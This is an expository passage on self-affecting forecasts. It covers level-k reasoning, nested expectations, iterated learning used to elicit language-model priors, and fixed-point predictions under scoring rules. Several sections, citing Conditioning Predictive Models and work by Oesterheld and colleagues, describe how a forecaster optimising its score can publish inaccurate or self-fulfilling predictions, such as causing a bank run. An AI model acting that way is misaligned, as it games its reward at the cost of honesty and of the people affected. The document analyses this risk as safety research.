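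Mixing the levels also removes the alternation that makes truncated simulation unreliable when people react strongly against a forecast. For *f*(*q*) = 1 − *q* and a base of 0.9, a predictor that averages over the lower levels with τ = 1.5 gives 0.1, 0.58, 0.530 and 0.522 at levels 1 to 4, and settles near 0.52. Camerer and colleagues encountered the same problem in a game where players want to enter a market only if few others do. The level-k assumption gives opposite predictions for even and odd levels, while their cognitive hierarchy model predicts that entry mostly rises with demand, as it does in experiments.

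When a game has several fixed points, the prediction can depend heavily on level 0. In the stag hunt, a player can take a safe payoff of 0.4, for example, or cooperate and receive 1 if everyone else cooperates and nothing otherwise. Everyone cooperating and everyone playing safe are both fixed points, just as bank depositors may all stay or all run. A level-1 player assumes that each of the others cooperates with probability one half. With one other player, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.5, so the level-1 player cooperates. With two others, the expected payoff is 0.25, so the level-1 player chooses the safe payoff. Players at every higher level make the same choice as the level-1 player. This matches the finding that larger groups cooperate less, but the assumption of random play at level 0 determines which of the two outcomes is predicted.

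Camerer and colleagues found that values of τ between 1 and 2 accounted for the results of nearly 100 games, and they suggest 1.5 as a general guess. Estimates for the guessing game varied with who was playing, from 1.6 for American high school students to 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. The model fails badly in three games where many people choose the equilibrium action although no number of reasoning steps leads to it. The best estimate of τ for those games is zero, which treats every player as choosing at random.

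### Others at the same depth or deeper

Every player in the hierarchy assumes that nobody else reasons as deeply. This excludes the case that matters most for a language model predicting its copies, which reason exactly as deeply as it does. Camerer and colleagues considered players who recognise that others share their level, but rejected this version partly because it requires finding a fixed point at every level. It also fitted their data less well, but human players are not copies of one another, so the poorer fit is little reason to leave copies out of a model's prior.

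The hierarchy also does not allow for someone who suspects that the other player reasons more deeply. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2021), in *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?*, tested how common this is by asking people to value two games. The first is worth more to anyone who can predict the opponent by reasoning step by step. In the second, the opponent has an action that is best whatever anyone else does, so predicting it only requires believing that the opponent is rational. About half of the choices suggested difficulty in predicting the opponent, and one participant complained of "back-and-forth thinking ad infinitum". Among participants who believed their opponent was rational, 64% behaved as if they could not model what the opponent would do.

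Such a person has no use for a prior over lower levels, but can still use a prior over the opponent's possible actions that assigns some probability to each action a rational player might take. A language model predicting a more capable model is in the same position. It can still average over the numbers the other model might publish, although it cannot reproduce the reasoning behind each one.

### Agents that plan with models of each other

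The guessing game ends after one move, but in longer interactions an agent can revise its prior about another agent as it watches what happens. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extends a standard method for planning under uncertainty, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), to this case. In a POMDP, an agent cannot see the state of the world directly. It keeps a probability distribution over the possible states, updates it after each observation, and chooses the actions with the best expected reward. In an interactive POMDP, the distribution also covers possible models of the other agent, including what that agent believes.

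They illustrate this with two agents who each face two doors. Opening the door that hides a prize gives a reward of 10, and opening the one that hides a tiger gives -100. An agent can also listen for a growl, which gives a reward of -1. The growl comes from the correct side 85% of the time. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side, so an earlier growl may no longer indicate where it is. The simplest way to allow for the other agent is to treat it as noise that opens each door with probability 0.1 per turn. An agent that does this learns less from repeated growls, since the tiger might have moved between them. An agent with a model of the other can listen for creaking doors and work out when the other is likely to have heard enough to open one.

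A computer can carry out the nesting only if it stops at some level. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build their finitely nested version up from level 0, where an agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats the other agent's actions as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about which level-0 model describes the other agent, a level-2 agent has beliefs about models up to level 1, and so on. At any level, an agent may also consider models in which the other agent does not reason, such as one in which every action is equally likely. The recursion therefore always ends in a fixed rule that maps situations to probabilities of actions, which has the same function as the base prediction. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) likens these nested beliefs to hierarchical priors in statistics, in which the parameters of one prior have a prior of their own.

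An agent at level *l* that considers at most *M* models at each level has to solve on the order of *M*ˡ ordinary planning problems, or about 1,000 at level 3 with ten models per level. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) reduces this by predicting the other agent with a simpler nested model based on the cognitive hierarchy. Planning time for this model grows only in proportion to depth. The model assumes that the other agent behaves much as if it could observe the world fully, and the paper shows that this works well when agents sense accurately and control their actions precisely.

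### Belief hierarchies without a bottom

Game theorists also study infinite hierarchies of beliefs. Harsanyi (1967) and Mertens and Zamir (1985) considered players with beliefs about the world, about each other's beliefs, about beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. Such a hierarchy can't be written out in full, so Harsanyi represented each player's private information as a type, and gave each type a probability distribution over the other players' types.

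Suppose that a forecaster is either calm or alarmed and a model is either confident or worried. A confident model thinks the forecaster is calm with probability 0.9. A calm forecaster thinks the model is confident with probability 0.8, and an alarmed one thinks so with probability 0.3. The confident model therefore expects the forecaster to assign a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75 to the model being confident. Once the worried model's probabilities for the forecaster are also specified, a short table determines the beliefs at every depth, so no cutoff is needed.

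The table has no base prediction, but someone still has to choose its probabilities. It also doesn't specify what each type publishes. Finding that out requires a set of forecasts, one for each type, that are all correct given the others. This means solving for a fixed point rather than approximating the recursion. In general, no computer can handle an infinite hierarchy exactly. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that there are more possible types than computable models, and that an agent with infinitely nested beliefs can approach the best action but cannot in general compute it. An agent with unlimited foresight would have to model the other agent's model of itself, and this self-reference leads to an impossibility result much like the proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell for every program whether it will finish. An agent with finitely nested beliefs avoids the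 impossibility, but may fail to predict an opponent who reasons more deeply.

*Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind**, combine the hierarchy with interactive planning and let an agent learn how deeply others reason. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute goals and beliefs to others. Their agent starts with the Poisson hierarchy but is unsure of its mean, so it places a Gamma distribution with parameters *a* and *b* on τ. This gives an initial estimate of *a*/*b*. After *m* rounds in which the other agent played at levels *k*₁ to *k*ₘ, the estimate becomes

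(*a* + *k*₁ + … + *k*ₘ) / (*b* + *m*)

With *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, the estimate starts at 1.5. If the other agent plays at levels 2, 3, 2 and 3, the estimate rises to 13/6 (about 2.2). To keep the computation manageable, the agent solves a separate planning problem for each level the other might be at, then averages each action's value across those levels. Zhu and colleagues left experiments to future work.

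This procedure corrects the prior over depths but not the base, because level-0 agents act at random or follow a simple rule that the designer picks. The agent also needs that base to recognise which level an action belongs to. At the threshold bank, for example, a forecast of 0.02 fits every level above 0 if the base is low, but no level if the base is high.

### How economists choose level 0

Economists have usually assumed that level-0 players choose every action with equal probability, which Camerer and colleagues call a "placeholder assumption". It is convenient because it applies easily to any game and gives every action some chance of occurring, so one surprising choice cannot reduce the likelihood of the whole data set to zero. But Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) point out in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* that it is often implausible. Even someone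 who gives no thought to the other players would rarely pick an action that always gives everyone a low payoff, and nobody would expect them to.

Another approach assumes that level-0 players favour whatever stands out. Crawford and Iriberri (2007) applied it to hide-and-seek games, where they assumed that level-0 players favour conspicuous places, such as the leftmost one. They estimated how conspicuous each place was from the same choices they wanted to explain. Wolff (2017) measured salience separately, in four different experiments. When any of these measurements replaced the estimates, the model no longer explained how people hide and seek. A modified version, in which players follow salience when payoffs are equal, did fit those games, but it failed in a game where players try to avoid matching each other. A level 0 chosen to fit one game may therefore be of little use in another.

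Few researchers have tried to observe level 0 directly, and the results conflict. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Level-0 Models for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, review two attempts that used the guessing game. Agranov, Caplin and Tergiman put players under time pressure and treated their first choices as level 0. These choices were close to uniform. Burchardi and Penczynski had teammates send each other arguments for a choice and read the starting points out of the messages, and these were clearly not uniform. Deeper reasoners attributed starting points to others that were very similar to those level-0 players proposed, so people seem to have a fairly good prior about unreflective behaviour in this game.

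Wright and Leyton-Brown fit level 0 to data. They use simple rules that a person could follow without predicting anyone, such as choosing the action with the best possible payoff, the best worst case or the fairest outcome. Each rule that recommends an action adds to that action's probability, with weights fitted to data from ten earlier experimental studies. A version with four rules greatly improved predictions for new games in all three models they tested, including the level-k model and the cognitive hierarchy. Fairness received by far the largest weight. The models' accuracy also became more similar, which suggests that some of the apparent differences between theories of reasoning came from poor assumptions about level 0.

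The choice of level 0 also changes the estimated depth. Using the same players and choices each time, Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated that 32% of players were at level 0 when level 0 meant uniform play, 37% when it used the four rules, and 58% when it used a richer set of eight. An estimate of how deeply someone reasons is therefore only as reliable as the assumption about where the reasoning starts. The same is true when researchers fit such models to the choices of language models.

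The opposite danger is that a flexible level 0 may do the reasoning itself. GameNet, a neural network from 2016, learned its level 0 from data and predicted best when its designers removed all the higher levels. d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025), in *ElementaryNet*, proved that GameNet's supposed level 0 could work out a best response to another player. The higher levels may therefore have been redundant even if people do reason step by step. Their replacement level 0 cannot work out such a response, because it first combines the two players' payoffs for each outcome of the game into a single number, such as their sum or difference. This discards too much information to work out what the other player wants and respond to it.

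With this restriction, the higher levels were necessary. Without them, the predictions were about as poor as those of the hierarchy with uniform play. With them, the predictions matched GameNet's. The form of the prior over depths made little difference, since a Poisson distribution did about as well as distributions that stopped at level 1 or level 3. The definition of level 0 mattered far more. A version that considered only a player's own payoffs lost most of the improvement, and the full version placed over 75% of players at level 0, compared with 33% under uniform play.

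A prior over published forecasts can hide reasoning in the same way. If forecasters who write about troubled banks already allow for how depositors will react, a model that learns its prior from their published numbers starts from the results of their recursion, even if it does none itself.

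## Why nested forecasts move towards the prior

Forecasts can depend on one another even when nobody acts on them. Suppose a bank's loss for the year is already fixed, and many analysts estimate it before the bank publishes it. A newspaper could ask each analyst for an estimate, then for a prediction of the average estimate, then for a prediction of the average prediction. Each further question adds a level of nesting, and on average the answers move closer to what the analysts believed before they looked at any evidence.

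### How each level discounts the evidence

The analysts share a prior, which here is a probability distribution over the loss itself rather than over what others will say. It is a normal distribution with mean *y* = 0.4, in billions of dollars. The true loss is *t* = 0.8. Each analyst privately finds evidence that suggests a loss of *x*, which equals *t* plus an independent random error. The prior has precision *a* and the evidence has precision *b*, where precision is one divided by the variance. By Bayes' rule, an analyst's best estimate of the loss is

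(1 − *m*)*y* + *mx*, where *m* = *b*/(*a* + *b*)

If the evidence is as precise as the prior, *m* is 0.5. The errors cancel out across many analysts, so the average estimate is (1 − *m*)*y* + *mt*, or 0.6.

An analyst who predicts this average does not know *t* and has to use the estimate above in its place. The prediction is therefore

(1 − *m*)*y* + *m*[(1 − *m*)*y* + *mx*] = (1 − *m*²)*y* + *m*²*x*

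The average of these predictions is (1 − *m*²)*y* + *m*²*t*, or 0.5. Every further level replaces *t* with the same estimate, which multiplies the weight on the evidence by *m* again. The average *k*-th order expectation is therefore

(1 − *m*ᵏ)*y* + *m*ᵏ*t*

The first three orders are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45, and the tenth is 0.4004. In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris and Shin (2002) proved the formula by induction for a case where *y* is a public signal, such as an official statistic. The algebra is the same for a shared prior, because in both cases everyone knows *y* and knows that the others know it.

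Suppose an analyst has a prior mean of 0.4 and evidence that suggests a loss of 0.9. The evidence may be too high, so the analyst moves only halfway towards it and estimates 0.65. For the same reason, the analyst expects the other analysts' evidence to average 0.65. They will also move only halfway from 0.4 towards their evidence, so the analyst predicts that their estimates will average 0.525. This prediction discounts the analyst's evidence twice, first because it is an imperfect guide to the loss and again because the others discount their own evidence. The prior mean is not discounted at either step, so the prediction is closer to it than the analyst's own estimate is.

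The third-order figure of 0.45 is a good answer to the question the newspaper asked, but a poor estimate of the loss. A reader who knew *y*, *m* and the depth could undo the discounting by multiplying the distance from the prior by eight, which gives 0.8. But an error of 0.01 in the reported figure would then become 0.08.

The shortcut that Hubinger and colleagues describe, replacing a model's simulation of other predictors with a prior, works well in this setting. A model predicting the tenth-order expectation could answer 0.4 and be wrong by only 0.0004. The shortcut is less accurate when the evidence is precise. With *m* = 0.9, the evidence has more than half of the weight up to the sixth order and 35% at the tenth.

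Copies of a language model that read the same documents have the same evidence, so each can work out the others' estimates exactly and nesting changes nothing. Copies that read different documents are like the analysts, because they have different evidence but share a prior from their training. A single forecaster who keeps all earlier evidence also avoids the drift towards the prior, because by the law of iterated expectations, what you expect your own estimate to be next month equals your estimate today. Arun's chain of monthly election forecasts should therefore not drift, as long as each later model has the same prior and sees everything the earlier one saw. As Morris and Shin point out, the law fails for the average expectation of a group whose members have different evidence.

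Morris and Shin used the formula to study people who want their answers to be accurate but also close to everyone else's. Each person gives accuracy a weight of 1 − *r* and closeness to others a weight of *r*. The best answer is then a weighted average of all the orders of expectation, with weights 1 − *r*, (1 − *r*)*r*, (1 − *r*)*r*² and so on. Random stopping gives each depth these same weights when the probability of stopping is 1 − *r*. With *r* and *m* both at 0.5, the average answer is 0.533, compared with 0.6 for people who care only about accuracy.

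Because people rely too heavily on the public signal, making it more precise can make their answers less accurate. If *r* is 0.75 and private evidence has a precision of 16, raising the public signal's precision from 1 to 2 increases the mean squared error of their answers from 0.080 to 0.083. People who want to differ from others give private evidence too much weight, and the result reverses.

### Samet's theorem and forecasters with different priors

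The drift towards the prior does not depend on normal distributions. Samet (1998), in *Iterated Expectations and Common Priors*, illustrates the general result with two economists, Eve and Adam. Someone asks Eve what return she expects on IBM stock, then asks Adam what answer he expects Eve gave, then asks Eve what answer she expects Adam gave, and so on. A second sequence starts with Adam's estimate of the return.

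The theorem assumes a finite number of possible states of the world and players who always give the true state a positive probability. The players can come in any order, as long as each one appears infinitely often. Samet proved that the nested expectations always converge, and that the limit is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If no evidence is common knowledge among the players, they share a prior exactly when, for every quantity, every order leads to the same limit. That limit is the quantity's expected value under the shared prior. If some evidence is common knowledge, the limit takes it into account.

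The proof treats each player's beliefs as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each player has a table of the probabilities they would assign in each state, and taking that player's expectation means multiplying by the table. Repeated multiplication averages away the differences between states, so the result stops depending on which evidence anyone received. A player's prior is a distribution that their table leaves unchanged, and a shared prior is one that every player's table leaves unchanged.

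Allen, Morris and Shin (2006) note in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets* that with normal distributions, each level brings the average expectation closer to the prior mean, while with other distributions it can move away from it at some step before the sequence converges. Di Tillio (2001) showed in *Iterated Expectations with Common Beliefs* that the sequence may not converge if a player can give the true state a probability of zero.

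If forecasters have different priors, the limit can depend on whose estimate is innermost. Suppose Ann's prior mean for the bank's loss is 0.4 and Bob's is 0.7, each knows the other's prior, and both give their private evidence a weight of 0.5. The sequence converges to 0.5 if the innermost estimate is Ann's and to 0.6 if it is Bob's, because the innermost forecaster's prior receives two thirds of the weight and the other's receives one third. The private evidence still has no weight in the limit.

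*Higher-Order Expectations* (Golub and Morris, 2017) gives the condition under which the limit depends only on who the innermost forecaster is, and not on the order of the others. The forecasters must hold consistent views about what each of them is likely to estimate, however much they disagree about the outcome. The limit is then the innermost forecaster's average estimate under this shared view, which can differ from that forecaster's own prior mean. With two forecasters, the condition always holds. For Ann and Bob, the average estimates under the shared view are 0.5 for Ann and 0.6 for Bob, which gives the two limits above. With three or more forecasters, the order of the others can matter too.

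When forecasters anticipate several others, the limit also depends on how much attention they give to each one. *Expectations, Networks, and Conventions* (Golub and Morris, 2020) shows that if everyone has the same information but different priors, the limit is an average of the priors weighted by network centrality. A forecaster is more central when others, especially central ones, try to anticipate them. For example, suppose two forecasters each give 80% of their attention to a famous third one and 20% to each other, while the famous one attends to both equally. The famous forecaster's prior then has 44% of the weight. If that prior has a mean of 0.7 and the other two have means of 0.4, the limit is 0.533.

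Two of their other results are less reassuring. The first, which they call the "tyranny of the least-informed", is that the limit comes close to the prior of whoever has the worst evidence. If Bob's evidence became precise enough to deserve a weight of 0.99, both of the limits above would fall to about 0.40, Ann's prior mean, because Ann's weaker evidence makes her fall back on her prior at every second level. The second is a contagion of optimism. If every forecaster, except those whose own expectations are already very high, thinks the others are slightly more optimistic, the nested expectation can climb close to the highest estimate that any evidence would justify. A language model with a slightly wrong view of how other models differ from it could make a similar error, which would grow with each level.

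Surveys suggest that differences in priors matter in practice. In *Higher-Order Beliefs in Survey Data*, Coibion, Gorodnichenko and colleagues asked firms about the economy and about what other firms expected. Models in which firms had private evidence but shared a prior did not fully fit the answers. Allowing firms to have different long-run priors fixed the shortcomings, but adding level-k reasoning did not.

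### Asset prices

The economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper contest in which readers win by choosing the faces that other readers will choose. Allen and colleagues modeled this with an asset that will pay *t* after a fixed number of trading dates. Traders buy it on one date and sell it on the next, so they care about the next price rather than the final payment. Apart from random variation in supply, today's price is the average expectation of tomorrow's price, tomorrow's price is the average expectation of the price after that, and so on until the payment.

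Prices on earlier dates are more deeply nested forecasts. With three trading dates and the numbers used for the bank's loss, the average price is 0.45 on the first date, 0.5 on the second and 0.6 on the third, before the asset pays 0.8. Traders' average estimate of the payment is 0.6 throughout, so on the first two dates the average price is further from the truth than their average estimate. These figures are for a limiting case in which traders are so averse to risk that prices reveal none of their evidence. When prices reveal some of it, the average price is closer to the average estimate, but Allen and colleagues prove that it remains further from the truth than that estimate until the last trading date.

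Allen and colleagues also examined traders who hold the asset until it pays. With two dates and very noisy supply, these long-term traders produce an average price of 0.6 on both dates, while short-term traders produce 0.5 and then 0.6. Both groups have equally good evidence, so the lower first price comes entirely from the nesting. The slow adjustment resembles the momentum that other researchers have found in share prices, but the paper's argument is theoretical, and momentum may have other causes. Allen and colleagues cite simulations in which the difference between short-term and long-term traders was fairly small.

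### Chains of learners

Evidence can also fade in iterated learning, where each predictor learns from the output of the one before it, as people do when they learn a language from others who once learned it themselves. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analysed a chain of such learners. Each learner starts from a prior *P*(*h*) over hypotheses about what produced the data it sees. After seeing data *d*, it chooses a hypothesis *h* at random according to the posterior *P*(*h*|*d*), the probability of *h* given the data, and uses *h* to generate data for the next learner.

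As the chain grows, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis converges to its prior probability, whatever data the first learner saw. To see why the chain stays at the prior once it gets there, suppose one learner's hypothesis follows the prior. The data that this learner generates then have their overall probability *P*(*d*), and the next learner holds hypothesis *h* with probability

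Σ *P*(*h*|*d*) *P*(*d*) = *P*(*h*)

where the sum runs over all possible data. The procedure is a form of Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method that draws each variable in turn given the current values of the others. Griffiths and Kalish explain the convergence intuitively. The first data are a single piece of information, while the prior affects every learner's conclusion.

Suppose each analyst in a series reads one report about a bank, decides whether the bank is sound or troubled, and writes a report for the next analyst. They all start with a 10% prior probability of trouble, and each report matches its writer's view 80% of the time. If the first writer believes the bank is troubled, the next three analysts believe the same with probabilities 0.25, 0.13 and 0.10. Clearer reports slow this return to the prior but don't prevent it. If reports match their writers' views 99% of the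 time, the probability is still 0.75 for the third reader but falls to 0.20 by the twentieth. As the chain gets longer, its output reflects the prior more and the original evidence less, as with the nested estimates of the loss.

The theorem requires all learners to have the same prior and to know how hypotheses generate data. The chain must also be able to get from any hypothesis to any other, without settling into a regular cycle. The learners must sample from the posterior. If they always choose the most probable hypothesis, the result depends on both the prior and the quality of the data. In the example with 80% accuracy, an alarming report raises the probability of trouble to only 0.31, so no reader concludes that the bank is troubled. With 99% accuracy, readers always believe the report, and in the long run half of them think the bank is troubled, five times the prior probability. A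 language model that always gives its most likely answer would resemble these learners.

### Eliciting a language model's prior

If the result of a long chain doesn't depend on its starting data, running a language model in such a chain should reveal the model's prior. Psychologists had already used this method on people. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) applied it to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from April 2024. In one task, the researchers told the model a man's age and asked how long he would live. If the model predicted 65, they drew a new age at random between 1 and 65 and asked again. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each task, without training the model between rounds. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to 1 because the method assumes that learners sample their answers.

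Zhu and Griffiths first tried the method on tasks with known results for people:

- For lifespans and five other everyday quantities, such as film takings and baking times, the most common values matched those for people. GPT-4 did better on the reigns of pharaohs, which people tend to overestimate.
- For coin flips, the model saw the results of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in 100. The final answers clustered near 0% and 100% heads, as they had in human experiments.
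- For cause and effect, the model estimated how strongly a protein influenced a gene. The resulting prior resembled the human one. It also predicted GPT-4's answers to new questions, with a correlation of 0.86 where the protein promoted the effect and 0.79 where it prevented it. A uniform prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely, achieved 0.85 and 0.72, so the improvement was modest.

The researchers then asked the model about events with no agreed date. The model received a year for a preliminary step, such as human-level AI, and predicted when the main event would follow. The median years were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a Mars colony. These dates are now mainly of historical interest, since the model's knowledge ended in December 2023. They also depend on the researchers' choice to draw each new year for the preliminary step from a uniform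 distribution, although few people would consider human-level AI equally likely to arrive in any year before superhuman AI.

In iterated learning, the experimenter decides how hypotheses generate data. If the subject assumes a different process, the chain may settle on something other than the subject's prior. *PriorProbe* (2026), which studies how people judge facial expressions, raises this as a general problem with the method.

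Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, found a more specific fault in the coin task. A model that sees seven heads in ten flips might answer 70 in 100 without using a prior. The next ten simulated flips would vary around 70% heads, and the chain would wander until it produced all heads or all tails, then stay there. The answers would pile up at the extremes even though the model had no belief that coins are completely biased. Cui and Yu suggest checking for this by starting the chains from different values. If a chain samples from a posterior, its long-run results should not depend on where it started, whereas a chain that copies frequencies ends in all heads with a probability equal to the starting share of heads.

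Cui and Yu ran this check on six models. GPT-4o mini behaved like the copying model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku gave answers centred on 50% heads wherever they started, and Llama 3.1 70B consistently leaned towards tails. GPT-4o ended at all heads because it avoided predicting zero heads, and Gemma 2 2B showed the opposite pattern. In the lifespan task, the starting age did not matter for any model. The method therefore seems more trustworthy for lifespans than for coins. However, these models also date from 2024, and Cui and Yu tested only these two tasks.

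A language model may not have a single prior. In *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026) point out that a model's answers about each variable given the others need not fit any one joint distribution. If they don't, a chain can still converge, but to a compromise between inconsistent answers. They also asked Llama 3.1 8B for random numbers from simple distributions. Single draws from the base model were far from the requested distribution, and instruction tuning, the extra training that makes models follow requests, introduced a bias that repeated resampling did not remove. Models that sample this poorly do not meet the theorem's assumptions.

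Some chains may always depend on their starting text. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models repeatedly rephrase a sentence or translate it into another language and back. Some chains ended up repeating a small set of sentences, while others were still producing new ones when the experiment stopped. The variety of sentences could rise or fall depending on the temperature and the first sentence. If a chain gets stuck in a set of sentences that depends on its starting text, its output reflects both that text and the model's tendencies, and running it longer will not separate them.

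## Solving for a self-consistent prediction instead

A model could avoid needing a base prediction by solving the equation *f*(*q*) = *q*. For the bank with mild depositors, where *f*(*q*) = 0.3 + 0.5*q*, the solution is *q* = 0.6. That forecast stays correct when a copy of the model publishes it, whereas truncated simulation only approaches it. This works only if the equation has a solution, and if there are several, the model still needs a way to choose between them.

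### When a correct forecast exists

Suppose we graph the response map with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis. The fixed points are where the graph meets the diagonal. The graph can't be below the diagonal at a forecast of 0 or above it at a forecast of 1, so if it has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts that spread probability over many outcomes. Grunberg and Modigliani used the theorem in 1954 to argue that correct public predictions are normally possible.

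Upward jumps don't rule out a correct forecast. The graph still has to get from above the diagonal to below it, and an upward jump can't take it there, so it must cross the diagonal somewhere else. This is why the bank with the sharp threshold has correct forecasts despite its jump. A downward jump can skip the diagonal, as in the social-distancing example, where no published forecast is correct.

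That example assumes that all policy makers react at exactly one half. Suppose instead that the chance of distancing rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the forecast goes from 0.45 to 0.55. A forecast of 0.5 is now correct, but truncated simulation would almost never find it. For example, a base of 0.49 gives 0.6, then 0, and then alternates between 1 and 0, so a model that solves the equation has a clear advantage here.

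Researchers disagree about how often real reactions jump. In *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, Harel (2026) argues that Grunberg and Modigliani's continuity condition fails in many ordinary cases. Shops charge $39.99 because demand drops at $40, and voters read polls as rounded figures. Harel also points out that in a town with ten voters, a candidate's share can take only eleven values. This last objection matters less for a language model that gives probabilities, since the probability of winning can take any value between 0 and 1.

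Some people react to a forecast by trying to make it false. Grunberg and Modigliani compared this to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show their coin first, and considered it unimportant in practice. Harel disagrees, and suggests that firms under price controls may deliberately create shortages to discredit the officials who set the price. People can also react in ways nobody could have foreseen, such as inventing a way to deflect an asteroid after reading that it will hit the Earth. Harel concludes that correct public prediction is impossible in such cases. The difficulty for a solver is slightly different, because it needs *f* to find a self-consistent prediction, and here *f* is unknown.

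### Which fixed point a solver finds

For a single probability, a solver can use bisection. It evaluates *f* at the midpoint of the range, keeps the half in which the graph has to cross the diagonal, and repeats. Ten evaluations narrow the answer to within 0.001. At the threshold bank, *f*(0.5) is 0.70, above the diagonal, so the solver keeps the upper half and ends at 0.70. On the smooth curve for bank runs, *f*(0.5) is 0.476, below the diagonal, so it keeps the lower half and ends at 0.1. In both cases, testing 0.5 first determines which prediction the solver finds, and so how likely a run is, much as the base prediction does in truncated simulation.

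A solver could instead find every fixed point and publish the one with the best expected score. A correct forecast of *p* has an expected squared error of *p*(1 − *p*). At the threshold bank, this is 0.0196 for a forecast of 0.02 and 0.21 for 0.70. The solver therefore publishes 0.02 and depositors stay calm, while a truncated simulation that starts from 0.5 publishes 0.70 and makes a run likely.

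The good result is a coincidence, because the same solver picks the bad outcome for a weaker bank that fails with probability 0.30 if depositors stay calm and 0.98 if they run. With the same threshold of 0.4, both probabilities are fixed points, and their expected squared errors are 0.21 and 0.0196. The solver publishes 0.98 because near-certain failure is easier to predict than a 0.30 chance of failure, and the bank then almost certainly fails. Truncation from a base of 0.10 gives 0.30, which leaves the bank with a 0.70 chance of survival.

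*Conditioning Predictive Models* calls solving for a self-consistent prediction more dangerous than approximation, because a model optimizing for accurate forecasts has an incentive to find outcomes that become almost certain once it predicts them. Highly predictable worlds are generally not good ones, and the paper gives the example that dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

The paper gives two reasons not to rely on people refusing to act on a forecast of disaster. First, if they did refuse, the model would have an incentive to find predictable futures that merely seem good to the people reading the forecast, and people judge complicated, distant futures badly. Second, even an obviously bad forecast can come true when each person gains by acting on it. If a trusted model predicts that a share price will fall, shareholders as a group would do better to hold on, but each of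 them would do better to sell.

The argument applies only to a model that selects its forecast for accuracy, which Hubinger and colleagues consider plausible but don't assume of models in general. Bisection doesn't select for accuracy, although it also led to a run on the threshold bank. Much of the danger therefore lies in how a model chooses among fixed points, a choice that doesn't arise when the equation it solves has only one solution.

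### Scores that reward incorrect forecasts

Even when there is only one fixed point, the forecast with the best expected score is often a different number. Oesterheld and colleagues studied this for proper scoring rules, whose reward for honesty can fail once forecasts influence events. The expected squared error of publishing *q* is

(*q* − *f*(*q*))² + *f*(*q*)(1 − *f*(*q*))

The left-hand term is the forecast's own inaccuracy and the right-hand term is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome. A forecaster with influence can accept some inaccuracy in exchange for a more certain outcome. For a smooth response map, the best forecast strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

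*q* − *f*(*q*) = *f*′(*q*)(*q* − ½)

where *f*′ is the slope. The error equals the slope multiplied by the forecast's distance from one half. For example, if *f*(*q*) = 0.16 + 0.2*q*, the only fixed point is 0.2. The best-scoring forecast is 0.1, after which the true probability is 0.18. So a forecaster with modest influence would understate the risk by almost half.

With the mild depositors, expected squared error is lowest at a forecast of 1. The bank then fails with probability 0.8, so the expected error is 0.20, compared with 0.24 at the honest forecast of 0.6. The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models on text, penalises false certainty more heavily. Even so, the forecast with the best expected score is about 0.82, which makes the true probability of failure 0.71.

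On the smooth curve for bank runs, the fixed points at 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected squared error of 0.09. A forecast of 1 has a lower expected error, 0.054, because it leads to a run with probability 0.946. A forecaster scored on expected squared error would therefore announce that a run is certain, and that announcement would cause the run.

These cases are typical. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule and any forecast strictly between the extremes, there is a response map that has that forecast as its only fixed point but gives another forecast a better score. They also show that if a smooth response map is drawn at random from a reasonably spread-out distribution, the best forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it lies at the edge of the possible range. The threshold bank is an exception because its map is flat on both sides of the jump,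 so small changes in the forecast don't affect the outcome.

With two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on the steepest slope of *f* can fix the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues use a scoring rule whose penalties for error grow exponentially with the forecast, roughly as *e*^(*kq*). The error is then at most the steepest slope divided by *k*. To keep it within 0.01 when slopes are at most 1, *k* has to be 100. A small mistake near two thirds is then penalized about 17 million times as heavily as the same mistake near one half, so a model trained on this rule would learn little about moderate probabilities. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee has a similar imbalance.

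The exponential rule also leaves the choice among fixed points open to manipulation. It favours the highest one, which is 0.70 for the threshold bank. Its mirror image favours the lowest, so a designer who knows that failure is the bad outcome could use that instead. But *Conditioning Predictive Models* objects that rewarding a system for bringing about specified outcomes amounts to building an agent, which leaves little point in using a predictor.

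With three outcomes, such as survival, rescue and failure, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecaster's influence is weak, the smallest error any rule can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to that influence. Most questions people ask language models have more than two possible answers, so the negative result is more relevant.

Oesterheld and colleagues estimated the typical error of a forecaster that maximises a quadratic score. They used 1,000 random linear maps from the forecast to the resulting true probabilities of five outcomes, and 948 gave a result within the time limit. The Euclidean distance between the reported and true probabilities averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of these cases. Random linear maps are a crude model of how people react to forecasts, so these figures mainly show that the errors need not be small.

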